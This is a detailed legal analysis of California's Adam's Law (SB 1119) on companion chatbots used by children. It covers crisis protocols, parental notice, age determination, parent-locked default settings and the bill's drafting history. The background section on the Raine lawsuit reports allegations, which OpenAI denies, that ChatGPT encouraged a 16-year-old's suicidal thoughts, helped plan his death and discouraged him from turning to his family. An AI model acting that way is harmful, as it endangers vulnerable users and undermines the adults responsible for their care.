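# Crisis protocols and parental notification in California's Adam's Law (SB 1119)

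## What is Adam's Law, and which chatbots and children does it cover?

Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119, or SB 1119) is a California statute about children's use of companion chatbots. These are AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, and it adds sections 21810 to 21818 to the state's Business and Professions Code. From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use such a chatbot must have a crisis procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, notify a parent in some cases, and keep certain default limits that only a parent can change. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after talking about suicide with ChatGPT.

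Legislators were still amending the bill on 28 August, three days before it passed, and some summaries of the law describe earlier drafts. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, reproduces the chaptered text, the final version filed with the Secretary of State. However, the summary at the top of the page lists an annual public report by the Attorney General, which the chaptered text does not require.

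### The Raine case

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork and for his interests in music, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics, the Los Angeles Times reported in *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that the chatbot validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to their lawyers' summary in Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They also allege that it cut him off from his family. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

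The parents' allegation most relevant to the later law is that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold while ChatGPT continued the conversations. The center advised the plaintiffs' lawyers, so this is one side's account. The parents also allege that OpenAI had the technology to block such conversations and used it against requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If all this is right, OpenAI's systems at least partly detected the danger, but the company did not respond adequately.

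In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his statements to ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had recurred for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports from the same filing that Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI also pleaded "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", as quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. In product liability, a maker can sometimes escape or reduce its liability by showing that the user did something with the product that the maker could not have foreseen.

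The two accounts could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still produce dangerous replies in between. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal. In a 17 December 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate the suit with 11 others against OpenAI, so that one judge would manage cases filed in different counties. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers by 4 August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership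 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Raines' co-counsel at Tech Justice Law helped file four more suits on 14 October and expects them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a trial date or of a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. His parents' claims rest on general liability law, not Adam's Law. Section 21817 leaves duties and remedies under other law unchanged.

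### From SB 243 to SB 1119

California already had a chatbot law, SB 243, when Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026. Padilla also wrote SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires every operator to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of the protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Operators must also disclose that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might take it for a human.

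SB 243 went further for minors, but only where the operator *knows* that the user is a minor. The operator must tell those users that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a company that never finds out its users' ages has few known minors to protect.

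The Legislature also sent Newsom AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, in the same session. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using these tools at all. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes his promise to work on a new bill the following year that would build on SB 243.

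Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, jointly proposed a ballot measure. A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure's contents and the sponsors' approach, and argued for ordinary legislation instead. The sponsors had halted the effort by 1 July, when an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, as attempts to build on the measure's framework. SB 1119 is named after a boy whose parents are suing OpenAI.

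A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators loosened its compliance duties, while some of the child safety groups that supported it wanted it stronger. The Senate first passed it by 39 votes to 0 on 19 May, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows. On 31 August the Assembly passed an amended version by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and the Senate accepted the amendments the same day, again by 39 to 0.

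### Which chatbots count

Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The system must have a natural language interface and give adaptive, human-like responses. It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions.

The key word in the definition is "capable". Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that a system falls within the definition if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to, even if it was not designed for companionship. On that reading, the law probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends. The lawyers who petitioned to coordinate the ChatGPT suits describe it in very similar terms, alleging a persistent memory, human-like mannerisms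 and a capacity to supplant human relationships.

The best argument the other way lies in the exclusions. Three come from SB 243, and Adam's Law adds the last two:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game bots whose replies stay within the game and that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
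- stand-alone voice-command speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to draw an emotional response
- chatbots that a college or university offers exclusively for use in educational settings
- chatbots that an organisation offers exclusively to its own staff for use at work

A general assistant does a great deal of productivity work and technical assistance, but it is hard to fit under the first exclusion, which contains the word "only", if it will also talk a user through a break-up. Switching off the chatbot's memory for children would not obviously help a company, since the definition is based on what the system is able to do. Neither statute names a product, so whether general assistants are covered remains open until a court or the Attorney General addresses it. A company with a popular general chatbot would take a considerable risk by assuming that its product falls outside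 the definition.

The school exclusion covers only postsecondary institutions, so a companion chatbot that a high school provides to its pupils is not exempt on that ground.

### Which companies and which children

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Small companies are not exempt from the core duties, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the independent audits until 2032. Most of the duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. An operator that bars children must still carry out the age check and publish a description of how it does so, and public prosecutors can enforce these duties.

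Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18, so a 17-year-old gets the same crisis protocol as a 9-year-old, though a few settings differ by age. The definition of a parent includes legal guardians but excludes the parents of an emancipated minor, a young person who is already legally independent of them. Because only a parent may change a child's default settings, a literal reading leaves nobody who can change an emancipated minor's.

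### Finding out who is a child

SB 243 protected minors only if the operator knew they were minors. Section 21811 of Adam's Law closes this loophole by requiring every operator to either determine each user's age or treat all users as children.

An operator that chooses to determine age starts with the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), a 2025 California law that requires the makers of operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account on a device. The operating system or app store then passes an age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over) to each app that requests it. Eichen and Leong point out that a developer who receives this signal legally counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. The operator of a chatbot in an app therefore complies largely by requesting the signal and attaching it to the right account.

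Determining a user's age is harder when the chatbot runs in a web browser, because the operator may not receive an age signal. An operator that cannot determine age from a signal must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor. The Attorney General is writing regulations to define that standard. They were not final as of 16 September 2026, when Eichen and Leong wrote that they had been proposed in May and were due by the end of the year. The proposed regulations would permit age estimates from facial analysis, checks of government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. A user's own declaration of age would not count, nor would terms of service that restrict a product to adults.

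The two standards are somewhat inconsistent, because the device signal starts from whatever age someone enters at setup, while the proposed rules for browsers would reject an age that the user types in. A child is well covered if a parent sets up the phone correctly, but a child who set it up alone with a false birth date may reach the chatbot as an adult without the operator breaking the law.

Alternatively, an operator can skip age determination and apply the child protections to all users. This may appeal to a small service that wants to collect as little data as possible. However, the default settings include a limit of two hours a day and no memory of earlier conversations, and an operator that chooses this option may not change them for anyone unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An adult who wants more than two hours would have to establish their age, so a large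 commercial chatbot would probably still need age checks.

The text extends the crisis protocol, the default settings, and the advertising and data rules to everyone on this route, but does not mention the risk assessments or audits. Those apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined", and it is unclear whether that phrase covers a company that never determines anyone's age.

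### When the duties start

SB 1119 has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on the default date of 1 January 2027. Several of its sections set later dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect, including the choice between age determination and protection for all; SB 243's rules for known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | The crisis protocol, parental notice, parent-only settings, and advertising and data limits begin; operators also start SB 243's annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention |
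| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General's public complaint channel and for operators' first tests of their safety features with children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of chatbots already on the market |

The dates in the first two rows leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors without a delayed date, but the duties that replace them start on 1 July. As written, California will therefore go six months without a chatbot-specific rule that requires break reminders for minors, an AI disclosure to every known minor, or measures against sexually explicit material. Another 2026 bill that amends the same section, 22602, could close the gap.

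The gap looks like an accident of late drafting. The committee's July list of the bill's provisions does not include the deletion of the older duties, although the trade group TechNet was already complaining about overlap with SB 243. The deletion removed some of that overlap, but nobody seems to have matched the end of the old duties to the start of the new ones. Section 21811 starts in January but does not fill the gap, because the protections it requires operators to extend to everyone are in sections that are not operative by then.

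The gap matters less for suicide and self-harm, because SB 243's general protocol stays in force throughout for users of every age, as does its duty to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial where a reasonable person would be misled also stays in force. Companies have had the three lapsing protections in place since January 2026, and few are likely to remove them for half a year and then build stricter versions by July. But if a child's chatbot stops giving break reminders between January and July, the parent could not use either statute to demand them back.

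## What must a chatbot company do when a child talks of suicide or self-harm?

From 1 July 2027, a company that allows children to use its companion chatbot must refer a child who talks of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If the company determines that the child is about to act, it must also either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A company that always chooses the crisis line never has to alert a parent before harm occurs. It must try to reach a parent only when it knows of a death or serious self-harm.

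The duties before harm occurs are in section 21812(d)(1) of the chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces. The duties afterwards are in section 21812.5.

### The protocol and the referral

Section 21812(d)(1) requires a documented crisis response protocol. Its stated purpose is to "mitigate any material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a child. Although that purpose concerns the chatbot's replies, the required elements concern the company's response to the child. Every protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, a stronger response to an imminent threat, and an advance warning that a parent may hear about risks.

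These elements are a minimum, because the list opens with "including, but not limited to". A company could refer a child to a hotline every time and still break the law if it did nothing about the risk that the chatbot's other replies would encourage suicide. This matters for conversations like those alleged in the Raine case. A separate paragraph of SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

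The referral must be clear, point to an appropriate service such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and come with "timely in-service support". The enacted text does not specify what a child has to write before the referral is due. Earlier drafts, published by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, required a referral if the operator determined that a child had expressed suicidal ideation or an intent to self-harm. Legislators deleted that condition on 17 August. SB 243 already requires a referral after any expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a sensible company will use the same trigger for both laws. A child who voices suicidal thoughts should therefore get a referral even without a plan.

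Other paragraphs of SB 1119 limit the "support" a chatbot can give. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the product is a regulated medical device. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking a safety concern to a professional or an appropriate adult. These limits allow a short, kind reply that gives a crisis line and suggests talking to a trusted adult, but not an improvised course of therapy.

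### A parent or a crisis line

The stronger duty applies if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The operator must then take at least one of two actions:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the accounts are linked and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so
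- give the child streamlined access to 988, the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, or to an equivalent helpline, directly or through the child's device

The clause sets conditions on notifying a parent but none on connecting a child to a crisis line, so a company can use the connection for every child in every situation. It has to build the connection anyway, because a child without a linked account has no parent on the service to notify. Offering the connection to children with linked accounts satisfies the clause for them too, so using it for everyone is the cheapest way to comply for a company that wants a single procedure.

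The connection adds little to the ordinary referral, which already gives the child a number. It lets the child reach that number in fewer steps, but on many phones a number on the screen already works as a link that starts a call.

The record-keeping rules give companies a slight reason to offer the crisis line rather than notify a parent. A company that notifies a parent under this clause must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, and they may become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that only offers the crisis line has to preserve them only if it later learns of serious harm. But Adam's Law still allows ordinary negligence suits, and a company that concluded a child was about to die and told nobody would be poorly placed to defend one. A company concerned mainly with such suits may prefer to offer the crisis line and also notify a parent.

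In a press release, Senator Padilla's office listed "provisions requiring notice to a parent" if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if the operator is aware that the child has engaged in self-harm. Every full draft before 28 August required notice to a linked parent in some circumstances, though at other thresholds. But the enacted text makes notice one of two options, and the press release omits the other. Parents who rely on the press release may assume their child is safe if the company does not contact them.

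A parent could check the company's child safety policy, which must include a high-level description of its crisis response protocol. A good policy would say plainly whether the company notifies parents of imminent threats, but the term "high-level" may let a company be vague about this.

The law does not require the company to end the conversation, have a person review it, or call the emergency services. AB 1988, a separate 2026 bill, proposed a stricter procedure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required the operator to pause the chatbot after a second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the matter. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked AI developers to publish a protocol on whether and when they would report conversations about self-harm to mental health professionals, the police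 and parents, a request the committee reproduced in its July analysis of SB 1119. Of those three groups, Adam's Law addresses reports only to parents.

### When notice could endanger the child

Parental notice is not an option where it would "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". For example, a child may have told the chatbot that a parent is violent, or would throw her out if the parent learned what the conversation was about. The company must then provide the crisis-line connection, since it still has to do one or the other. The clause does not expressly forbid also contacting the parent, but a company that did so knowing of the danger would take a serious legal risk and put the child's safety at risk.

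The law gives no test for this danger. Read literally, "risk a threat" is an easy standard to meet, and a cautious company could decide it applies to many families. Usually the only evidence will be what the child has written, perhaps weeks earlier. The default setting that disables persistent conversational memory need not prevent a company from keeping that evidence, because the law's definition of such memory excludes the use of information necessary to ensure the child's safety. A company may therefore keep a note that a child has described violence at home and check it before contacting anyone, instead of relying only on the current conversation.

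A company that notifies a parent must also tell the child "that the parent is being notified". The child has no right to stop the notice, and the wording does not require the company to give any warning before sending it. A company would be wise to ask first whether contact with the parent would be dangerous, at least when asking takes only a minute, but the company decides whether to ask.

The company must also warn children with linked accounts, in clear and age-appropriate language, that a parent may be told if the chatbot detects "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being". This threshold is far lower than a credible and imminent threat because the wording has not changed since 25 March, when the bill required parental notice of a much wider range of risks. A child may therefore believe that the company reports every sad conversation, even if it never notifies parents before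 harm occurs, and some children will probably hold back as a result.

Children without linked accounts get no such warning, although the company may have to contact their parents after serious self-harm.

### After a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 is the law's only provision that requires parental notice without offering an alternative. It applies when an operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, and preserve any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. It must do both as soon as practicable. It must keep the records in a usable and exportable form for at least three years, and it may not delete the child's account while the records are associated with it.

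This duty applies even without a linked account. It does not repeat the exception for notice that would endanger the child, or the duty to tell the child about the notice. A company could therefore have to alert a violent parent that a child has self-harmed, even if that parent's violence led to the self-harm. The company's best argument for withholding notice is that giving it would not be "practicable", but this is weak because the word ordinarily means feasible rather than wise. If the company can reach more than one parent or guardian, it can choose the safer one, since the text requires notice only to "a parent". The lack of a safety exception looks like an oversight. Legislators added that exception to the clause on imminent threats on 28 August and rewrote this section the same day without including it.

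The operator must notify a parent after serious harm only if it "has not yet provided notice" of an imminent threat. Taken literally, this means a company that warned a mother about a threat in March would not have to contact her again when it learned in June that her son had seriously hurt himself. A court might well reject that reading, but a careful company should notify her again anyway.

The words "based on" are a bigger problem because they could describe either how the operator knows of the harm or what caused it. On the first reading, the duty applies only if the operator learns of the harm from the child's conversations. On the second, it applies only if the conversations led to the harm.

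The drafting history favours reading the words as being about knowledge. The 17 August version covered an operator that knew or had reason to know of a death or serious self-harm, including where a child's conversations indicated a risk and the account then became inactive. The reference to conversations seems to be a remnant of that passage. But on this reading the duty would hardly ever cover a death, since a child cannot report their own death to a chatbot. If the words are about causation, deaths are covered, but a company can avoid the duty by denying that its chatbot played a part, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. Since both readings have problems, the safest course for a company is to treat any reliable news of serious harm as enough to trigger the duty.

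The section does not specify what a notice must contain. A parent who wants to see the conversations can request them under the state's existing consumer privacy law. Section 21812.5 expressly preserves that option but gives parents no new right to the transcripts.

The duties after a death or serious self-harm do not cover adults, even if an operator skips age checks and protects all its users as children, because section 21811 does not mention section 21812.5.

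### How the threshold changed

The bill began as a statement of intent in February and got its first detailed text on 25 March. Between then and 28 August, the rule on when to notify a linked parent before harm occurs changed three times.

| Version | When the company had to act | Time limit | Alternative to parental notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The child's account showed a substantial risk of a covered harm | 24 hours | None |
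| 28 April, unchanged on 25 June | Same | 12 hours | None |
| 17 August | The operator knew or should have known of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | 12 hours | None |
| 28 August, enacted | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable | Direct connection to a crisis line |

The bill's rule from March to August was broad. "Covered harm" included financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination as well as physical and severe psychological harm, so a company would have had to notify a parent of a substantial risk that a child would lose money. The shorter time limit came from the Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies and Consumer Protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of 21 April lists the limit in the text as amended at the privacy committee's request.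 The analysis also describes the bill's required notices as minimal impositions.

On 17 August legislators narrowed the subject to suicide and self-harm but greatly lowered the threshold. Any conversation "related to" suicide or self-harm would have met it, which could include a child worrying about a friend or asking for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. A company would also have been liable for conversations it should have known about. The same amendments added the duty to tell the child about the notice.

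They also added the section on what happens after a death or serious self-harm, which was then much stricter than the enacted version. An operator would have had 12 hours to review the child's conversations, notify a parent if possible, and report the matter to local authorities and the Attorney General. It would also have had to keep every conversation with every child for as long as the chatbot was in use and for ten years afterward.

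Eleven days later, legislators replaced most of this with the enacted text. They raised the threshold, removed "should know", added the crisis-line alternative and the safety exception, and dropped the reports to the authorities. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 69 votes to 4 on 31 August, according to the roll call reproduced by CalMatters, though the State Senate's press release lists the vote as 64 to 4.

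The Senate's final floor analysis does not show who asked for either of the August changes to the crisis clause. Its summary of the Assembly's amendments covers definitions, disclosures, audits, memory, advertising and enforcement, but omits the new choice between a parent and a crisis line, which made parental notice optional.

In its letter, TechNet complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would both require a crisis protocol for the same behaviour, with different procedures and no instruction on which one prevailed. It objected to this overlap, not to notifying parents as such. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that one part of the "covered harm" definition, severe psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child", was nearly impossible to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded both objections in July, when that definition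 still determined whether a company had to notify a parent. The August drafts removed the definition from the crisis clause, which fits the coalition's complaint but does not prove that the coalition obtained the change.

SB 243's protocol remains in force alongside SB 1119's, so companies still have two sets of requirements for the same conversation, which industry wanted to avoid. One system can probably meet both, because SB 1119 adds to the older referral duty without contradicting it.

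Child safety groups concentrated on other parts of the bill. Encode AI, which supported the bill, cited the allegation that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam Raine from seeking his parents' advice. The amendments advocates requested in the July analysis mostly concerned simulated friendship and intimacy, rewards designed to keep children engaged, and the use of children's conversations for training. Oakland Privacy wanted the bill to protect adults too. None of these requests would have changed when a company must tell a parent about a suicide risk. The crisis-line alternative appeared three days before the final votes, which left little time to object.

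### The undefined terms

The law does not define "determines", "credible and imminent" or "as soon as practicable". The 17 August draft would have allowed the Attorney General to adopt regulations to carry out the law, but legislators deleted that power on 28 August. The meaning of these terms will therefore depend mostly on companies' own protocols, and later on the courts.

"Determines" is the most important of them, because the stronger duty begins only once the operator has made a determination. The advance warning to children uses a broader word, "detects", which suggests that an automatic flag on a conversation is not always a determination by the operator. A company could argue that it determines nothing until a member of staff has reviewed the flag. However, the law does not require human review, and a company that programs its system to treat certain flags as emergencies has arguably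 made the determination in advance. In a case like the Raines' under Adam's Law, the two sides would argue over whether the system's flags amounted to a determination.

The deletion of "should know" makes it harder to hold a company liable under this clause for a threat it missed. This might tempt a company to look less carefully, since it cannot determine that a threat exists in a conversation it never examines. But the company must still have a documented protocol that provides for imminent threats, and a protocol with no working way to identify them could not provide for them in practice. A prosecutor would do better to challenge the protocol as a whole than to argue about one missed conversation.

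"Credible" presumably excludes jokes, song lyrics, fiction and schoolwork. "Imminent" is harder to interpret, because the law sets no number of hours or days. It clearly covers a child who intends to die tonight. But if a child has a definite plan for the end of next month, a company could reasonably argue that the threat is not yet imminent, even though the child is in great danger. This seems to me the worst gap in the clause, because a parent could do the most with a month's warning.

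The threshold is broad in that it covers any self-harm, whereas section 21812.5 requires the self-harm to be "serious". The clause therefore covers a child who is about to cut herself but does not want to die.

"As soon as practicable" replaced a 12-hour limit and is not obviously weaker. Twelve hours is a long time if a child intends to act that night, and a fixed limit would have given companies an excuse to wait that long. Software can send a notice in seconds, so a company that waits until morning should have to explain why. A short delay for a person to check the conversation would be easier to defend, especially if the company is also checking whether the parent is dangerous. But a violation may be harder to prove than a missed 12-hour deadline, because a dispute over what was practicable may need expert evidence about the company's systems.

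### Three cases

Suppose a 15-year-old with a linked account writes that she feels worthless and sometimes wishes she were dead, but mentions no plan or time. The company must refer her to a crisis service, but it doesn't have to notify her parents. Under the 17 August draft, it would have had to notify them within 12 hours. The company may still choose to tell them, because the law's data rules allow it to share a child's personal information when necessary to protect user safety. If it does, it should apply the safety exception voluntarily, because that exception appears only in the clause on imminent threats. Conversations like this one are probably far more common than explicit threats, so the August amendments removed most of the required notices to parents.

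Suppose a 16-year-old with a linked account writes that he is going to end his life tonight, and the company determines that he means it. If it notifies his parents, it must do so as soon as practicable, tell him, and preserve the relevant conversations. If it instead shows him a button that connects him to 988, it has met this clause whether or not he presses it, and it does not have to check that he reached anyone. He could close the app without getting help, and his parents would not know. A jury in a negligence case might find that a reasonable company would have done more, but that claim would rest on general liability law. If he had earlier described his father as violent, and his father's was the only linked account, the crisis line might be the company's only option under the clause.

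The last case is a 14-year-old with no linked account. Even if he had said he was about to harm himself, the company would only have had to connect him to a crisis line. Three weeks later he returns and writes that he has been in hospital after seriously hurting himself, so the company now knows of the harm from his conversation. If "based on" refers to how the company learned of the harm, section 21812.5 applies, and the company must preserve the relevant records and notify a parent if practicable.

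Whether the company can reach a parent depends on what contact details it has. The age signal from the child's device contains only an age bracket, and the child may have signed up with their own email address. If a parent pays for the subscription, the billing details may be enough. The company could also ask the child for a parent's number. The law does not expressly require this, but it would be hard for the company to call notice impracticable if it hadn't tried. If the company learns of the child's injury from a teacher's report, it may have no duty under section 21812.5, unless a court reads "based on" as referring to what caused the harm.

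## Must parents be told when a child turns off a safety setting?

Adam's Law does not require a company to tell a parent when a child turns off a safety setting. Legislators removed that requirement from the bill on 17 August, though some news reports still listed it when Newsom signed the bill in September. The law instead locks four default settings so that only a parent can change them. It does not lock other settings, such as optional content filters or the link between a child's account and a parent's, and companies do not have to tell anyone when a child changes them.

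### The deleted clause

The duty first appeared on 25 March, in section 22612(d)(6)(C) of the bill's first detailed text. It required a company to give "prompt notice" to a linked parent if the child modified or disabled a privacy, safety or parental control setting. This applied only if the parent had "previously enabled or configured" the setting and the chatbot's design allowed the child to change it. The company therefore would not have had to tell a parent that a child had turned off a default protection unless the parent had set it themselves.

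The notice clause stayed the same in the versions of 28 April and 25 June, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. On 17 August legislators struck the paragraph on parental controls that contained it. They moved other parts of that paragraph, such as the duty to promote parental controls, into the paragraph on default settings, but not the notice clause. The version amended on 28 August does not include it either.

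Legislators do not appear to have given a public reason for the removal, and the Senate's final floor analysis does not mention it when summarising the Assembly's amendments. Industry pressure is one possible explanation, since the business coalition was already seeking amendments in a letter of 14 April, California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). But in the passages of TechNet's letter quoted in the Assembly's floor analyses, the complaints about design rules concern time limits, push notifications and the deletion of conversations, not notices about changed settings.

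It seems more likely that the drafters thought the clause was redundant. The same amendments strengthened the parent-only settings, and a company has nothing to report about a setting that a child cannot change. But the drafts from March to June had contained both parent-only settings and the notice clause, which was useful for the settings that children could change. Removing the clause left those settings with neither a parental lock nor a notice requirement.

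### The four parent-only settings

Section 21812(d)(3) of the chaptered text requires four default settings for every child:

- persistent conversational memory is off
- push notifications are off
- a single continuous session lasts at most one hour
- the child can chat for at most two hours a day in total, across all the company's companion chatbots

The company must let a parent with a linked account adjust each of these. The text sets no upper limit on daily use, so a parent could allow eight hours a day. If no parent's account is linked, the company may not change the defaults, even if a parent asks in writing. A 17-year-old whose parents never open an account therefore keeps the two-hour limit until she turns 18.

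The limit is hard on some older children because it covers homework as well as companionship. TechNet objected that the bill would impose the same limits on a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. A parent can quickly raise the limit, but that does not help a child whose parents refuse to link an account or do not know how.

The rules on time limits don't specify how long a break must be before a new session can begin, so a company might restart the hour after a five-minute pause. The law also doesn't specify how a company must check that the owner of a linked account is the child's parent. But a company that accepts any adult's account takes a legal risk, because only a parent or legal guardian may change the defaults.

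The drafts from March to June blocked push notifications only between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours, but the August drafts blocked them at all times. The memory rule's default was at first to delete conversations permanently within 48 hours. The 17 August draft replaced this with a ban on memory and on processing any personal information about the child, except where strictly necessary for the child's safety. On 28 August, legislators dropped the ban on processing, but other limits on the use of children's data remain.

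### Memory at 16 and the power to block access

For children under 16, memory stays off unless a parent turns it on. The rules for 16- and 17-year-olds, which legislators added on 28 August, are looser and badly drafted.

A company may store the conversations of a child aged 16 or older so that the child can continue them later, provided it does not use them to build "durable profiles" of the child. The text makes no such allowance for younger children, which implies that a saved conversation counts as memory if a younger child can reopen it. A 15-year-old may therefore need a parent's permission to continue a conversation about algebra from the day before.

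The company may not provide memory to older children "by default" unless it has controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. For example, it could prevent the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on topics the company has identified as especially risky. It could also use technical controls supported by research, such as limits on long conversations.

This condition is hard to reconcile with the main rule, under which memory is off until a parent changes it. If a parent always had to turn memory on, conditions for providing it by default would be pointless. The text is more naturally read as letting a company with adequate controls turn memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds without asking a parent. But the condition appears in a list of settings that "can be changed only by a parent", so a cautious company would leave memory off. If a company does turn it on,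 the text does not require it to tell the parent.

Parental controls must also let a parent block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. A company may offer the same control for older children but does not have to. The parent of a 16-year-old might get the same result by setting the daily limit to zero, since the text sets no minimum. A company could object that this would make the age limit on blocking pointless. The text does not specify whether an existing block ends when the child turns 16.

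### Notice compared with a lock

A lock is better than a notice for a setting that a parent wants to keep. A lock prevents the change, whereas a notice arrives afterwards and helps only if the parent reads it and acts. A lock also protects children without a linked account, whom the deleted clause would not have helped. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, argued that strict default privacy settings help parents who "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control", according to a floor analysis on CalMatters.

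A notice can cover many more settings without taking every choice away from the child. A parent may be willing to let a 17-year-old relax a filter on violent fiction, for instance, but still want to know about it. The deleted clause would also have given companies a reason to lock more settings voluntarily, because they would not have had to send notices about settings that children could not change.

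The table compares the enacted text with the deleted clause for a child who has a linked account.

| Setting | Can the child change it under Adam's Law? | Would the deleted clause have required notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The four parent-only settings | No, apart from the uncertainty about memory at 16 and 17 | No, if the company kept them locked |
| Protections against the harmful chatbot behaviour listed in the law | Almost certainly not | No, if the company did not let the child turn them off |
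| Other content filters | Yes, if the company allows it | Yes, if the parent had set them |
| Standing instructions to the chatbot | Yes, if the company allows it | Only if the parent had restricted them |
| The link to the parent's account | Yes, if the company allows it | Probably |

Content filters are in two rows because Adam's Law makes only some of them compulsory. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including romantic talk, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. Measures that a child could switch off would hardly be reasonable, and the law makes no exception for parents who would allow the behaviour. But companies may also offer filters for things not on the list, such as swearing or graphic horror, and a child could turn those off without a parent being told.

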